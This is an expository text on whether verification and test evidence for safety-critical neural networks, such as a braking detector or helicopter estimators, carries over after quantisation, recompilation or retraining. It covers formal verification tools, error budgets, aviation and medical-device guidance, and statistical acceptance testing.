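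The time this took roughly doubled with each extra bit. The median for one image was 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues achieved these times by repeatedly splitting each long sum into halves instead of adding the terms one by one, which gives the same total but makes the formulas easier to solve. With the ordinary layout, the 6-bit build took 3 hours 25 minutes and every build with more bits exceeded the 16-hour limit. Three other solvers could not handle even the 6-bit build.

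If the braking detector were this small and quantised to 8 bits, proving robustness around all 10,000 test images would take about four years of solver time at the median rate. The team would need that time again after each change of scale, rounding rule or weights. Repeating the miss-rate test on the same images would take very little time by comparison, so the objection that repeating verification takes too long applies mainly to proofs.

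Henzinger and colleagues cut verification time by computing rough bounds on every neuron's value, then removing the parts of the formulas that those bounds made impossible. For example, a neuron whose input is always negative outputs zero after ReLU, so the solver need not consider the positive case. On a 6-bit digit classifier with two hidden layers, the median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 5. Part of the gain came from a newer solver, which alone reduced the old method's time to 2,798 seconds. The medians exclude cases that timed out. When the permitted change was one grey level, the new method settled all 99 images, but at four grey levels it settled only 56%.

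In the same paper, Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the safety property is a formula about individual bits. This result seemed to set a limit on further progress. Verification in exact real arithmetic is NP-complete, which means roughly that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

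Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that many readers have misunderstood this result. They attribute the extra difficulty to the richer language for stating safety properties, and show that at a fixed precision verification is still NP-complete with either language. The earlier proof also relies on numbers whose width grows exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas an 8-bit processor uses numbers of fixed width. So quantisation does not by itself move verification into a harder complexity class. Verification may still be harder in practice, because rounding turns each neuron's smooth slopes into many small steps, and the fast methods for real-valued networks depend on the slopes.

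Later tools turned the problem into integer linear programming, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. They express rounding a number x to an integer y as two inequalities, y − x ≤ 0.5 and x − y < 0.5. If x is 66.3, only y = 66 satisfies both. Zhang and colleagues introduced this approach for quantised networks and reported that, on networks with 858 to 894 neurons, it was about a hundred times as fast as the best earlier method.

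*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to PyTorch's quantisation scheme, which allows per-channel scales and zero points. Earlier tools handled only simpler schemes. The next table shows the share of 100 images of digits for which the paper's tool, EQV, gave no answer within 30 minutes. The radius is the largest permitted change to any pixel.

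| Hidden layers | No answer at radius 4 | No answer at radius 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 100 neurons | 0% | 0% |
| Two layers of 100 | 3% | 16% |
| Two layers of 256 | 8% | 51% |
| Two layers of 512 | 11% | 82% |

Doubling the radius worsened results more than enlarging the network did. Running 20 threads in parallel improved results by less than 10%, and allowing more time helped EQV only slightly.

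By the end of 2023, these exact methods had verified networks of between one and two thousand neurons, or a little more at very low precision. Giacobbe and colleagues verified a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, but only at 6 bits, and every attempt at 7 bits or more ran out of time. The largest network in the table has about 670,000 weights and uses each once per image, while Henzinger and colleagues note that a large modern classifier can require more than a billion operations per image. A detector that takes full camera frames is far larger than any of these verified networks.

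Whether verification is exact also depends on how it models the hardware. The two inequalities for rounding turn 66.5 into 67, so they do not describe a chip that rounds halves to the nearest even number. Developers who verify the build again therefore still need to argue that the verifier's model matches the device. Szász and colleagues also warn that the shortcuts integer-programming solvers take may make their answers unsound.

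### The reply to the objection on cost

Defenders of re-verification can answer that the work needed for a new proof doesn't affect whether the old one holds for the new build. If repeating the full proof is too much work, a team can prove robustness for smaller disturbances or fewer images, or choose a smaller network, and limit the safety argument to what it has proved.

Much of the computing time also goes on a minority of difficult images. Before starting the integer solver, Huang and colleagues compute bounds for each neuron, and these alone are often enough for a proof when the disturbance is small. For one small convolutional network at radius 4, the integer solver alone took 28,235 seconds on 100 images and hit the five-minute limit on 94 of them. With the bounds, the method took 222 seconds and gave an answer for every image. The hardest cases were those where the disturbance was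 close to the largest that the network could withstand. A braking team could therefore repeat the easy proofs quickly after each change and learn on which images the network was only just robust.

Engineers can also make the build easier to verify. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If execution is deterministic and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding, interval bounds cover the device's output. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits. An 8-bit integer build, where the order of addition does not normally matter, may therefore be easier to verify faithfully than the floating-point network it came from. A team that expects to ship only the integer build could quantise first and put all its verification effort into that build.

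These replies work best for small networks with precise requirements. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a standard test case from aircraft collision avoidance, a network that receives five measurements and outputs one of five advisories. It must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because this requirement is directly about safety, a proof of it is worth renewing after every change. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "there is a pedestrian in this picture". A proof for the braking detector covers small disturbances to chosen images, so even a complete set of new proofs would support only a small part of the claim that the car brakes in time.

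Cordeiro and colleagues themselves accept an alternative to verifying the program that runs. Engineers could prove properties of the idealised network and then separately establish that those guarantees extend to the implementation. If they can prove that second step, this would answer the objection to borrowed evidence without requiring a full proof for each build.

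## The view that evidence carries over when the difference is bounded

Engineers can extend a proof or test from one build to another if they establish a bound on how far the two builds' outputs can differ. If the outputs never differ by more than ε on the same input, any claim that the old build met by a large enough margin also holds for the new build. The two builds still compute different functions, but engineers can use one bound for many claims instead of repeating the proofs and tests. This approach suits quantisation and recompilation better than retraining, which rarely gives a useful ε.

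### How much slack a claim needs

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The safety argument allows an error of 0.50 metres, and the reference model's largest error in the tests is 0.35 metres. On each test image, the new build's error cannot exceed its distance from the reference model's estimate plus the reference model's own error:

|new − true| ≤ |new − reference| + |reference − true| ≤ ε + 0.35

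The limit of 0.50 metres therefore leaves 0.15 metres for error added by the implementation. If the reference model's largest error had been 0.50 metres, ε would have to be zero, and the build would have to reproduce every output exactly.

A classifier needs twice as much slack, because the difference can lower the winning score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the old scores are a and b, with a > b, the new winning score is at least a − ε and the new runner-up is at most b + ε. The new margin is at least (a − b) − 2ε, so the class cannot change where the old margin exceeds 2ε. Suppose the braking detector scores a frame 0.62 for "obstacle" and 0.50 for "clear", a margin of 0.12. If ε = 0.05, the worst case is 0.57 against 0.55, and the car still brakes. If ε = 0.07, the worst case is 0.55 against 0.57, so the detector chooses "clear" and the car fails to brake.

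The margin result also limits negative flips. If 9,380 of the 9,500 images that the old detector classified correctly have margins above 2ε, at most 120 can flip, and accuracy on the 10,000 images cannot fall below 93.8%. If 40 of those 120 images show obstacles, the new build can miss at most 40 more obstacles than the old one. The real number will usually be lower, because rounding often moves both scores in the same direction and leaves the margin almost unchanged. A team may therefore get a tighter limit by bounding the change in the margin rather than the change in each score.

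A robustness proof can carry over in the same way if it establishes a margin as well as the label. If it proves that "obstacle" wins by at least 0.1 for every permitted disturbance, it also covers every later build whose scores stay within 0.05 of the reference model's for the same disturbances. A proof that "obstacle" merely wins doesn't establish how far the scores can move before the label changes. The team has to set the verifier to prove a margin when it first runs it.

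Successive changes use up the same margin. If each of three updates moves the distance estimate by up to 0.06 metres, the third build's estimate may differ from the reference model's by 0.18 metres. That is more than the 0.15 metres allowed, even though each build was close to the one before it. The team should therefore compare every build with the reference model.

A bound on the difference in outputs supports only claims about outputs, so the monitor's threshold, the execution time and the fault-injection results still need separate evidence.

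### Error budgets for each metric

Valot and colleagues, at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, turned this reasoning into a method for avionics. The designer lists every metric used to verify the trained network, together with its limit. For each metric, the implementation engineer calculates a budget, the most the metric can worsen if every output moves by up to ε. The trained network must meet each limit with at least that budget to spare. The tolerance for the build is the largest ε that keeps every metric within its limit.

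In this method, one group checks the trained network against the true answers, and another compares the build's outputs with the trained network's. The second group needs neither the labels nor any knowledge of the metrics, so a supplier could do the comparison.

If every output moves by at most ε, the mean absolute error rises by at most ε. Classification accuracy has no such formula, so Valot and colleagues try several values of ε, shift the scores in the worst direction, record the lowest accuracy each time and interpolate between the results. Interpolation can overestimate the worst-case accuracy, because accuracy falls in steps. If the lowest accuracy is 95% at ε = 0.04 and 93% at ε = 0.06, interpolation gives 94% at 0.05, where the true worst case could be 93%. Sorting the test images by margin would give the exact worst-case accuracy.

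For object detectors, the method shifts the corners of each predicted box. Detection metrics usually count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is above a threshold such as 50%. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is 75 pixels square and lies inside it, sharing one corner. The ratio is 5,625/10,000, or 56%. If the build makes the predicted box five pixels narrower and five pixels shorter, the ratio falls to 49% and the detection becomes a miss.

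Valot and colleagues tried the method on two networks for helicopters, both of which estimate a number instead of choosing a class. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements over 16 time steps, using three recurrent layers. The other estimates loads on the aircraft with three ordinary dense layers. These are the main budgets for the weight estimator on its 4,288 test samples:

| Metric | Trained network | Limit | Largest difference allowed |
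|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Average error (bias) | −0.017 | at most 0.03 in size | 0.012 |
| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It has the smallest margin here, so the build must stay within 0.008 of the trained network. The corresponding tolerance for the load estimator was 0.015.

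The next table shows the largest difference in each format. The 32-bit builds ran on an embedded PowerPC processor, and the others on an Intel server.

| Format | Weight estimator | Accepted at 0.008 | Load estimator | Accepted at 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.0000007 | yes | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit float | 0.003 | yes | 0.002 | yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | no | 0.01 | no |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes | 0.002 | yes |
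| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes | 0.01 | no |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no | 0.03 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no | 0.1 | no |

Moving the 32-bit weight estimator to the embedded processor used less than a ten-thousandth of its tolerance, which strongly supports carrying evidence across a careful change of runtime. The support is weaker for quantisation, since the 12-bit builds already failed and Valot and colleagues did not test 8 bits. A build that fails this test might still be acceptable if its R² is above the limit, but the team would have to measure R² on that build.

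The tolerances are too generous. For squared error, the basis of R², Valot and colleagues give a budget of ε² + 2ε × |bias|. That is correct if the build shifts every output by the same amount. In the worst case, however, the build pushes each output further in the direction of its existing error, and the budget is then ε² + 2ε × the mean absolute error. Suppose a network's two errors are +0.1 and −0.1, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the published formula allows a rise to 0.0101, but errors of +0.11 and −0.11 give 0.0121.

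With the corrected formula, the weight estimator's tolerance falls from 0.008 to about 0.003, and the load estimator's from 0.015 to a little over 0.003. The 32-bit builds still pass easily. The rounded figures are not precise enough to show whether the 16-bit floating-point weight estimator passes, because its difference of 0.003 is about equal to the new tolerance. The correction also agrees better with the published results for the load estimator, which list the bfloat16 and 14-bit builds as failures even though their printed difference of 0.01 is below the original tolerance of 0.015.

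### Four levels of replication

A team can reduce ε by specifying more of the computation. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations, such as convolution, on real numbers |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials |
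| SL3 | The registers and processor units that carry out each operation, and the rounding rule |

At SL1, for instance, the description has to specify what an 8-bit signed integer becomes when the processor adds 1 to 127. SL3 covers effects that do not appear in the source code. Some processors hold intermediate results in registers with extra precision. The processor rounds a value if the compiler runs out of registers and moves it to memory, but not if it stays in its register, so two compilations of the same program can give different outputs.

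Matching the trained network at SL3 means reproducing its outputs bit for bit. ε is then zero, so the old evidence about outputs applies without any budget, at least on the inputs compared. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues read the draft aviation standard as requiring the target to reproduce the execution in the training framework exactly. Claire Pagetti of ONERA co-wrote both papers, and the later one treats exact replication as an extreme option that would require engineers to reverse-engineer one version of a training framework that changes regularly. Valot and colleagues cite an earlier attempt at bit-exact replication of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which took a lot of work because so many parts of the software affected the result.

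Allowing a larger difference between the trained network and its implementation gives the implementer more freedom over the order of operations and the compiler settings, but the trained network then has to meet its limits by a wider margin. A team with little margin therefore has to specify both the order and the settings.

Existing file formats and tools do not support the higher levels well. According to Valot and colleagues, ONNX roughly provides SL0 but falls short of SL1, because it does not define how operations behave outside the range of a number format. They always had to adjust the exported file before a code generator would accept it. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. They also compiled the generated code without optimisation,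 so developers of a product that needs optimised kernels would have to show that its differences are as small.

### A bound on samples is not a bound on all inputs

The largest difference in these experiments is measured only over the test samples. That is enough for a claim about average error on the test set, and the transferred evidence is then as strong as the original measurement. A robustness proof covers every input in a region, including many that nobody has sampled, so it needs a bound over the same region.

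Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test inputs for simplicity and leave a sound proof of the bound to future work. As an alternative, they suggest limiting the probability that the difference exceeds the tolerance, and they warn that the test set may be the wrong sample for checking an implementation. Designers choose test inputs to represent operation, but the inputs that expose a saturating accumulator or an unsuitable calibration range may be rare.

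If the braking team tests 10,000 independent, randomly chosen frames and none exceeds the tolerance, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would do so under the same conditions. At 10 frames per second, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean one such frame every five and a half minutes on average. Most of those frames might have large margins and cause no harm, but they could also be concentrated in night driving, where a difference matters more. The estimate also doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker or unfamiliar images from a faulty lens, because these aren't random samples from the tested conditions.

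### Bounding the difference over a whole region

A tool has to analyse both builds together to bound the difference over a region. Suppose one neuron multiplies an input between 0 and 10 by 2, and quantisation changes the weight to 2.01. The old output lies between 0 and 20 and the new one between 0 and 20.1. From these two ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 20.1. But both builds receive the same input x, so the real difference is 0.01x, which is at most 0.1.

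Tools can pass such a difference from layer to layer. If the old and new inputs to a neuron are x and x′, and its weights are w and w′, then:

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x

If the next weight in the example changes from 3 to 3.02, the difference is at most 3.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.702. The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weight. ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, and each rounding of an activation adds at most half a quantisation step.

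The bound is exact in this small chain but becomes loose in real networks, because a simple analysis does not track how errors in different neurons are related. If two neurons both rise by the same amount, between 0 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the errors cancel. An analysis that uses only the two ranges still allows a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction. The bound gets looser with depth. If each layer could triple a difference, an error of 0.01 after the first of ten layers would give a bound of about 197 at the output, which would be useless even if the real difference were tiny.

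QEBVerif, published by Zhang, Song and Sun in 2023, combines this kind of analysis with an exact method. It first computes the difference layer by layer for a network with quantised weights and activations, which takes little compute but may not prove the required bound. If it doesn't, QEBVerif encodes both networks as an integer program, and a solver searches for an input where the difference is too large. This second step can settle the question, but its solving time grows as it does in bit-exact verification from scratch, and it has to represent two networks instead of one.

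CEG4N, published by Matos, Bessa and colleagues in 2022, uses equivalence checking to choose the quantisation. A search proposes the smallest bit widths that preserve the network's answers on a list of inputs. A verifier then looks for any input in the chosen region on which the quantised network gives a different answer. If it finds one, the tool adds that input to the list and searches again. If the verifier proves there is none, the quantised network gives the same answers as the original throughout the region. If the verifier runs out of time, the team knows only that the quantised network gives the same answers on the listed inputs.

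A proof of equal answers is less demanding than a proof of a small ε, because scores with large margins can move without changing the answer. It is also less useful, because it preserves the original network's mistakes along with its correct answers and guarantees no margin for the next change. Like a robustness proof, it would cover only small disturbances around chosen frames, not every frame the detector's camera might produce.

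### Reusing the work in an old proof

Some methods use the old proof to guide a new one, without bounding the difference between the networks. Verifiers often split a hard problem into cases according to whether a particular ReLU neuron is active, and split again until each case is easy. Finding a good set of splits takes much of the time. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues save the tree of cases from the original network, remove the splits that helped little, and start verifying the changed network from what remains.

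MUC-G4, a method that Li and Li published in 2025, starts from the reasons a proof succeeded. A solver proves robustness by showing that the conditions for an attack contradict one another. Often a small subset of these conditions is enough, for example that one neuron must be above 2 while its inputs can only bring it to 1.5. If quantisation raises that limit to 1.6, the contradiction remains and the solver can dismiss the case at once, but if the limit rises to 2.1, the solver has to examine the case again. The method also handles pruning, which removes weights or neurons.

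These methods always check the new weights, so they prove results about the changed network. An unhelpful old proof wastes time but doesn't make the answer wrong. Even someone who insists on verifying every changed build can therefore use them. They help most after small changes. After retraining, different neurons may matter, and the old splits may be no better than arbitrary ones. The methods also use the starting verifier's model of arithmetic, so a fast new proof in exact real numbers still has to be shown to hold for the device's arithmetic.

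### Proving the tolerance first

A team can also fix the tolerance before it chooses the arithmetic. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this for networks that control vehicles. It models control as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and an opponent disturbs the sensing, computation and actuation by up to a fixed amount at every step. A controller that keeps the vehicle safe against every such disturbance keeps it safe under any errors within that amount. Tools then assign bits to the fixed-point calculations so that the rounding error stays within the proven bound.

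In a simplified case, a controller halves a car's distance from the centre of its lane at every step, but each step also adds an error of up to ε metres. The car must stay within 1 metre of the centre. If it starts a step within 1 metre, it finishes within 0.5 + ε metres, so it stays within the limit at every step as long as ε is no more than 0.5. If the sensors and steering account for up to 0.3 metres of error, the computation can add up to 0.2. If the team later changes the bit widths or the rounding rule, it only needs to show that the computational error is still within 0.2 metres.

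Unlike a comparison on recorded data, this approach accounts for feedback in a control loop. A small difference in one output changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next input, so the two builds soon stop receiving the same data. The proof allows for an error at every step and does not assume that the total error stays small. Teuber and colleagues applied the approach to examples from cars and aircraft. The approach needs a mathematical model of the vehicle and a safety condition that engineers can write as a formula. Engineers could provide both for the decision to brake, but not for the recognition of a pedestrian.

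### How aviation guidance uses bounded differences

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives early guidance to companies and is not yet a binding set of rules. Several of its objectives concern the step from the trained network to the one that runs:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
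| SA-01 | Assess safety, including the particular risks of machine learning |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion or optimisation after training and validate its effect on behaviour and performance |
| IMP-05 | Develop the software and hardware under suitable assurance processes |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the defined properties of the model |
| IMP-07 | Identify the differences between the training platform and the verification platform and assess their possible effects |

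Under an earlier objective, IMP-01, applicants should set tolerances for comparing the outputs of the running and trained networks. EASA lets an applicant change the arithmetic during implementation, for example by quantising to fixed point, or use a faster convolution algorithm, if the model's behaviour stays the same to within those tolerances. If an optimisation does affect behaviour or performance, the applicant has to return to the learning process and verify the trained model with that change included.

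SA-01 supplies the limits from which engineers can work out the tolerances. Applicants should define performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often the component fails, and leave margins for the gap between performance on known data and on new data. The larger that margin, the less implementation error can be allowed. If the distance estimator has 0.15 metres to spare and its designers reserve 0.10 for unfamiliar roads, a new build can add at most 0.05 metres of error.

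The concept paper also lets applicants verify the model again instead of analysing the differences, since IMP-07 does not apply if they verify all the model's properties on the target platform. EASA expects IMP-06 to require formal methods or other specific techniques. An applicant who satisfies IMP-06 must still measure the running network's performance on the test set and verify its stability and robustness, under objectives IMP-08 to IMP-10. EASA therefore uses bounded differences to support tests on the final build, whereas Valot and colleagues present semantics preservation as a reason not to repeat the design-phase verification.

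In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations, from November 2025. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

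The companion industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives the draft a target date of 31 December 2026, six months later than planned. Supporting information and worked examples are due by the end of June 2027, so early users may have to decide for themselves how small a difference must be for the network's meaning to count as preserved.

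Both documents exclude networks whose failure would have the most serious effects. Aviation assigns each airborne item a level according to the worst effect of its failure, which can be catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C) or minor (D). EASA will initially accept supervised networks only at levels C and D, and the draft described by SAE International and EUROCAE has the same ceiling for aircraft. For ground systems such as air traffic control, the draft allows one level more than EASA does. Failures at levels A and B can kill people, so neither document yet covers a network as critical as one that decides when a car should brake.

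## The view that testing against limits fixed in advance is enough

Engineers who change a network usually test the new build against limits they set beforehand. Supporters argue that this is enough, because the alternatives rarely work on full-size networks. By the end of 2023, exact verifiers could handle networks of up to one or two thousand neurons, and bounds on the difference between two builds get looser as networks get deeper. For a detector that reads whole camera frames, a team can usually only measure the difference by testing both builds on samples.

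The original evidence was mostly statistical too. The braking team ran its detector on 10,000 images and counted the missed obstacles, but never proved that the miss rate was low. If a changed build passes the same test on the car's own processor, the claim about the miss rate has the same support as before. The test measures the build that runs in the car, so it doesn't depend on a verifier's model of the arithmetic or on a simulation of 8-bit rounding. It also works after retraining, when the team has no useful bound on how far the outputs have moved.

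This argument applies only to evidence that came from tests. The team can retune the monitor on the new build and repeat the fault injection, but tests on disturbed images cannot replace the robustness proof, however many are run. The longest execution time measured in a test also doesn't establish an upper bound.

### Back-to-back testing

In back-to-back testing, engineers give two versions of a program the same inputs and compare the outputs. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends it for checking that code matches its design model. *Back-to-Back Testing with Reactis*, from the testing-tool vendor Reactive Systems, cites sub-clauses 9.4.2 and 10.4.2 for this recommendation. According to *Back-to-back testing*, from PikeTec, which also sells testing tools, the recommendation concerns highly critical functions, such as those at ASIL C and D, the two strictest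 of the standard's four integrity levels.

MathWorks' *Evaluate Status of Back-to-Back Testing for Software Units* describes comparing a simulation of a design model with the code generated from it. The code can run on the development computer ("software in the loop") or on the target processor ("processor in the loop"). For a neural network, the trained reference model replaces the design model. The choice of machine matters because a fault such as ONNX Runtime's saturation on older x86 processors appears only on the affected hardware.

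Two versions can agree and both be wrong, so MathWorks first shows that the model meets its specification and then that the code matches the model. Engineers can also compare an old version of a model with a new one, which Reactive Systems' *Use Cases* calls regression testing.

PikeTec points out that the test inputs need not relate to any requirement, since the reference supplies the expected output. The braking team can therefore use unlabelled recordings. Its detector has only two classes, so whenever two builds disagree about a frame, exactly one is right. In the opening example, the old and new builds disagreed on 230 of 10,000 images. At that rate, they would disagree on 23,000 of a million recorded frames. The team could count every new error and every correction in the million by labelling only those 23,000. It would not find the frames that both builds get wrong, so it would still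 need a fully labelled set to measure the miss rate.

Borrowing the method from conventional software creates a problem with coverage. PikeTec recommends modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run on every input, with few decisions apart from clamps and ReLUs. A handful of frames might reach 100% coverage without including a night scene. The team therefore has to choose inputs for what they contain, such as headlights bright enough to exceed the calibrated range.

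The limits for the comparison depend on the kind of change. After a careful change of runtime, a team could allow tiny differences in the scores and almost no changed labels. After retraining, many labels should change, so the comparison is mainly useful for finding frames to inspect.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a build misses a share p of obstacles, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team that sees no misses can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n, and it needs about 30,000 trials without a miss to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

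A limit of zero misses also rejects many good builds. The next table shows how many trials are needed to support the same claim if the team allows a few misses, and how often a build with a true miss rate of 1 in 30,000, three times as good as required, would pass.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better build passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 53% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 65% |
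| 5 | 105,100 | 86% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans to allow no misses, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400 trials, a build with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Claims about larger miss rates take fewer trials to support, but the same reasoning applies. The braking team claims that its detector misses no more than 2% of obstacles. Suppose 5,000 of its 10,000 images show obstacles, and the old build missed 60 of them, or 1.2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, so the test supports the claim. For a new build's test to support the claim with 95% confidence, the team has to set the limit at 83 misses rather than 100, which is 2% of 5,000.

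These figures assume independent trials, and video frames are not independent. At 10 frames per second, 30,000 frames amount to 50 minutes of driving. If each obstacle stays in view for 10 seconds, those frames show only 300 different obstacles. A detector that fails on one frame of a parked van will often fail on the next, so the number of independent trials may be closer to 300, which would support a claim no stronger than 1 in 100.

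### Comparing two builds on the same images

When two builds run on the same images, the ones they both get right or both get wrong give no information about which build is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the changed answers. If b images are newly wrong and c are newly right, it computes:

(b − c)²/(b + c)

If the builds were equally accurate, new errors and corrections would be equally likely, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the opening example, 110 images are newly wrong and 120 are newly right, so the result is 100/230, or 0.43. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

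Comparing accuracy alone would discard useful information. With 10 corrections and no new errors, accuracy would rise by the same 0.1 percentage points, but the chance that all 10 changes would go the same way is about 0.2%. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the team had tested each build on its own set of 10,000 images, the uncertainty in the difference would have been twice as large, and the team would have needed about four times as many images for the same precision.

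The result of 0.43 doesn't show that the new build is safe. Testing missed obstacles and false alarms separately gives a very different picture:

| | Newly wrong | Newly right | McNemar result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 110 | 120 | 0.43 |
| Images with obstacles | 80 | 30 | 22.7 |
| Images without obstacles | 30 | 90 | 30.0 |

Either of the last two results would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. The new build's accuracy has risen, but it misses 110 of the 5,000 obstacles, or 2.2%, which is more than the 2% claimed. Fixed limits protect against this only if the team has set one for missed obstacles.

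McNemar's test is also a poor acceptance test by itself, because a small sample makes a bad build look acceptable. If only three answers changed and all were new errors, the statistic would be 3, below the threshold of 3.84. A build with 1,000 new errors and 1,000 corrections would also pass, with a score of zero.

A better rule requires evidence that any loss is small. The team fixes the largest loss it will accept, called a non-inferiority margin, and the new build passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, the example build passes on accuracy, which changed by between −0.2 and +0.4 points with 95% confidence. It fails on missed obstacles, whose rate rose by between 0.6 and 1.4 points. A separate limit on negative flips would cover the build that fixed 1,000 errors and introduced 1,000 others.

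### Rare hazards

Critics object that random test images contain very few of the situations most likely to kill someone. Suppose 1 in 1,000 obstacles is a person lying in the road. A test with 30,000 obstacles includes about 30 such people. If the detector misses none of them, the team can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 10 people lying in the road. A new build that misses 5% of such people would still have a 21% chance of detecting all 30.

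The overall claim of 1 in 10,000 can be correct while the rate for this group is far worse, because the group is too small to affect the average much. Supporters can correctly reply that the old build's test had the same weakness, but the old build may also have years of uneventful service behind it, and that record doesn't carry over to a retrained network.

A better reply is to sample rare hazards deliberately and give each one its own limit. About 3,000 independent examples of people lying in the road, with no misses, would support a claimed miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for that group. Collecting them would be expensive, and using staged or simulated scenes would require a further argument that they resemble real ones. This approach also covers only hazards that somebody has thought of.

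### Reusing a test set

An unacceptable build can pass a test by luck. If the risk of that is 5% per test and a team tries 20 unacceptable builds, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same images usually lowers that chance, because similar builds tend to fail on the same ones. But if engineers see which images the last build missed, they can adjust the next one until it handles those images without improving it on any others.

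Keeping the images secret solves much of the problem. An independent group can hold them and tell the engineers only whether each build passed. To keep the total risk of a wrong pass at 5% over as many as 20 attempts, the group can allow each attempt a risk of 0.25%. If no misses are allowed, supporting a claim of at most 1 miss in 10,000 then takes about 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. This holds even if the engineers design each build in response to the last failure, as long as they stop at the first pass. Each later release needs either a new risk allowance or new images, and new images are always needed once roads, cameras or vehicles have changed.

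Retraining with a new random seed gives a new network, so a team can easily try again after a failure. If a training recipe fails the limits nine times in ten and the team reruns it until one network passes, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first run would have been. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes stating in advance how often a run of the recipe fails the acceptance criteria. By the same calculation as for misses, 59 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail. That many runs is practical for a small detector but not for a large language model.

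### Predetermined change control plans

A test is worthless if the team chooses the limit after seeing the result, because the team can always choose one that the build passes. For example, it could measure 2.2% misses and then decide that 2.5% is acceptable. Choosing the measure afterwards has a similar effect, since a team that records twenty measures can usually find one that improved.

US medical device regulation lets a manufacturer fix the limits in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022.

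FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gave final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. The current version, FDA (2025), has the same title and dates from August 2025. The guidance is not binding. FDA's broader guidance on AI devices over their whole life was still a draft in July 2026, according to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026).

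A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software applies them automatically, and whether all devices receive the same update.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the network, evaluate it and deliver the update. It includes the study design, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria for each change.
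3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. They should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and must keep the device within its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting new sources of the same kind of input, running on different compatible hardware or an updated operating system, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. FDA's own illustrations, all hypothetical, show where a plan stops:

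| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity inside a fixed margin of the original | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | New phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Thermal cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
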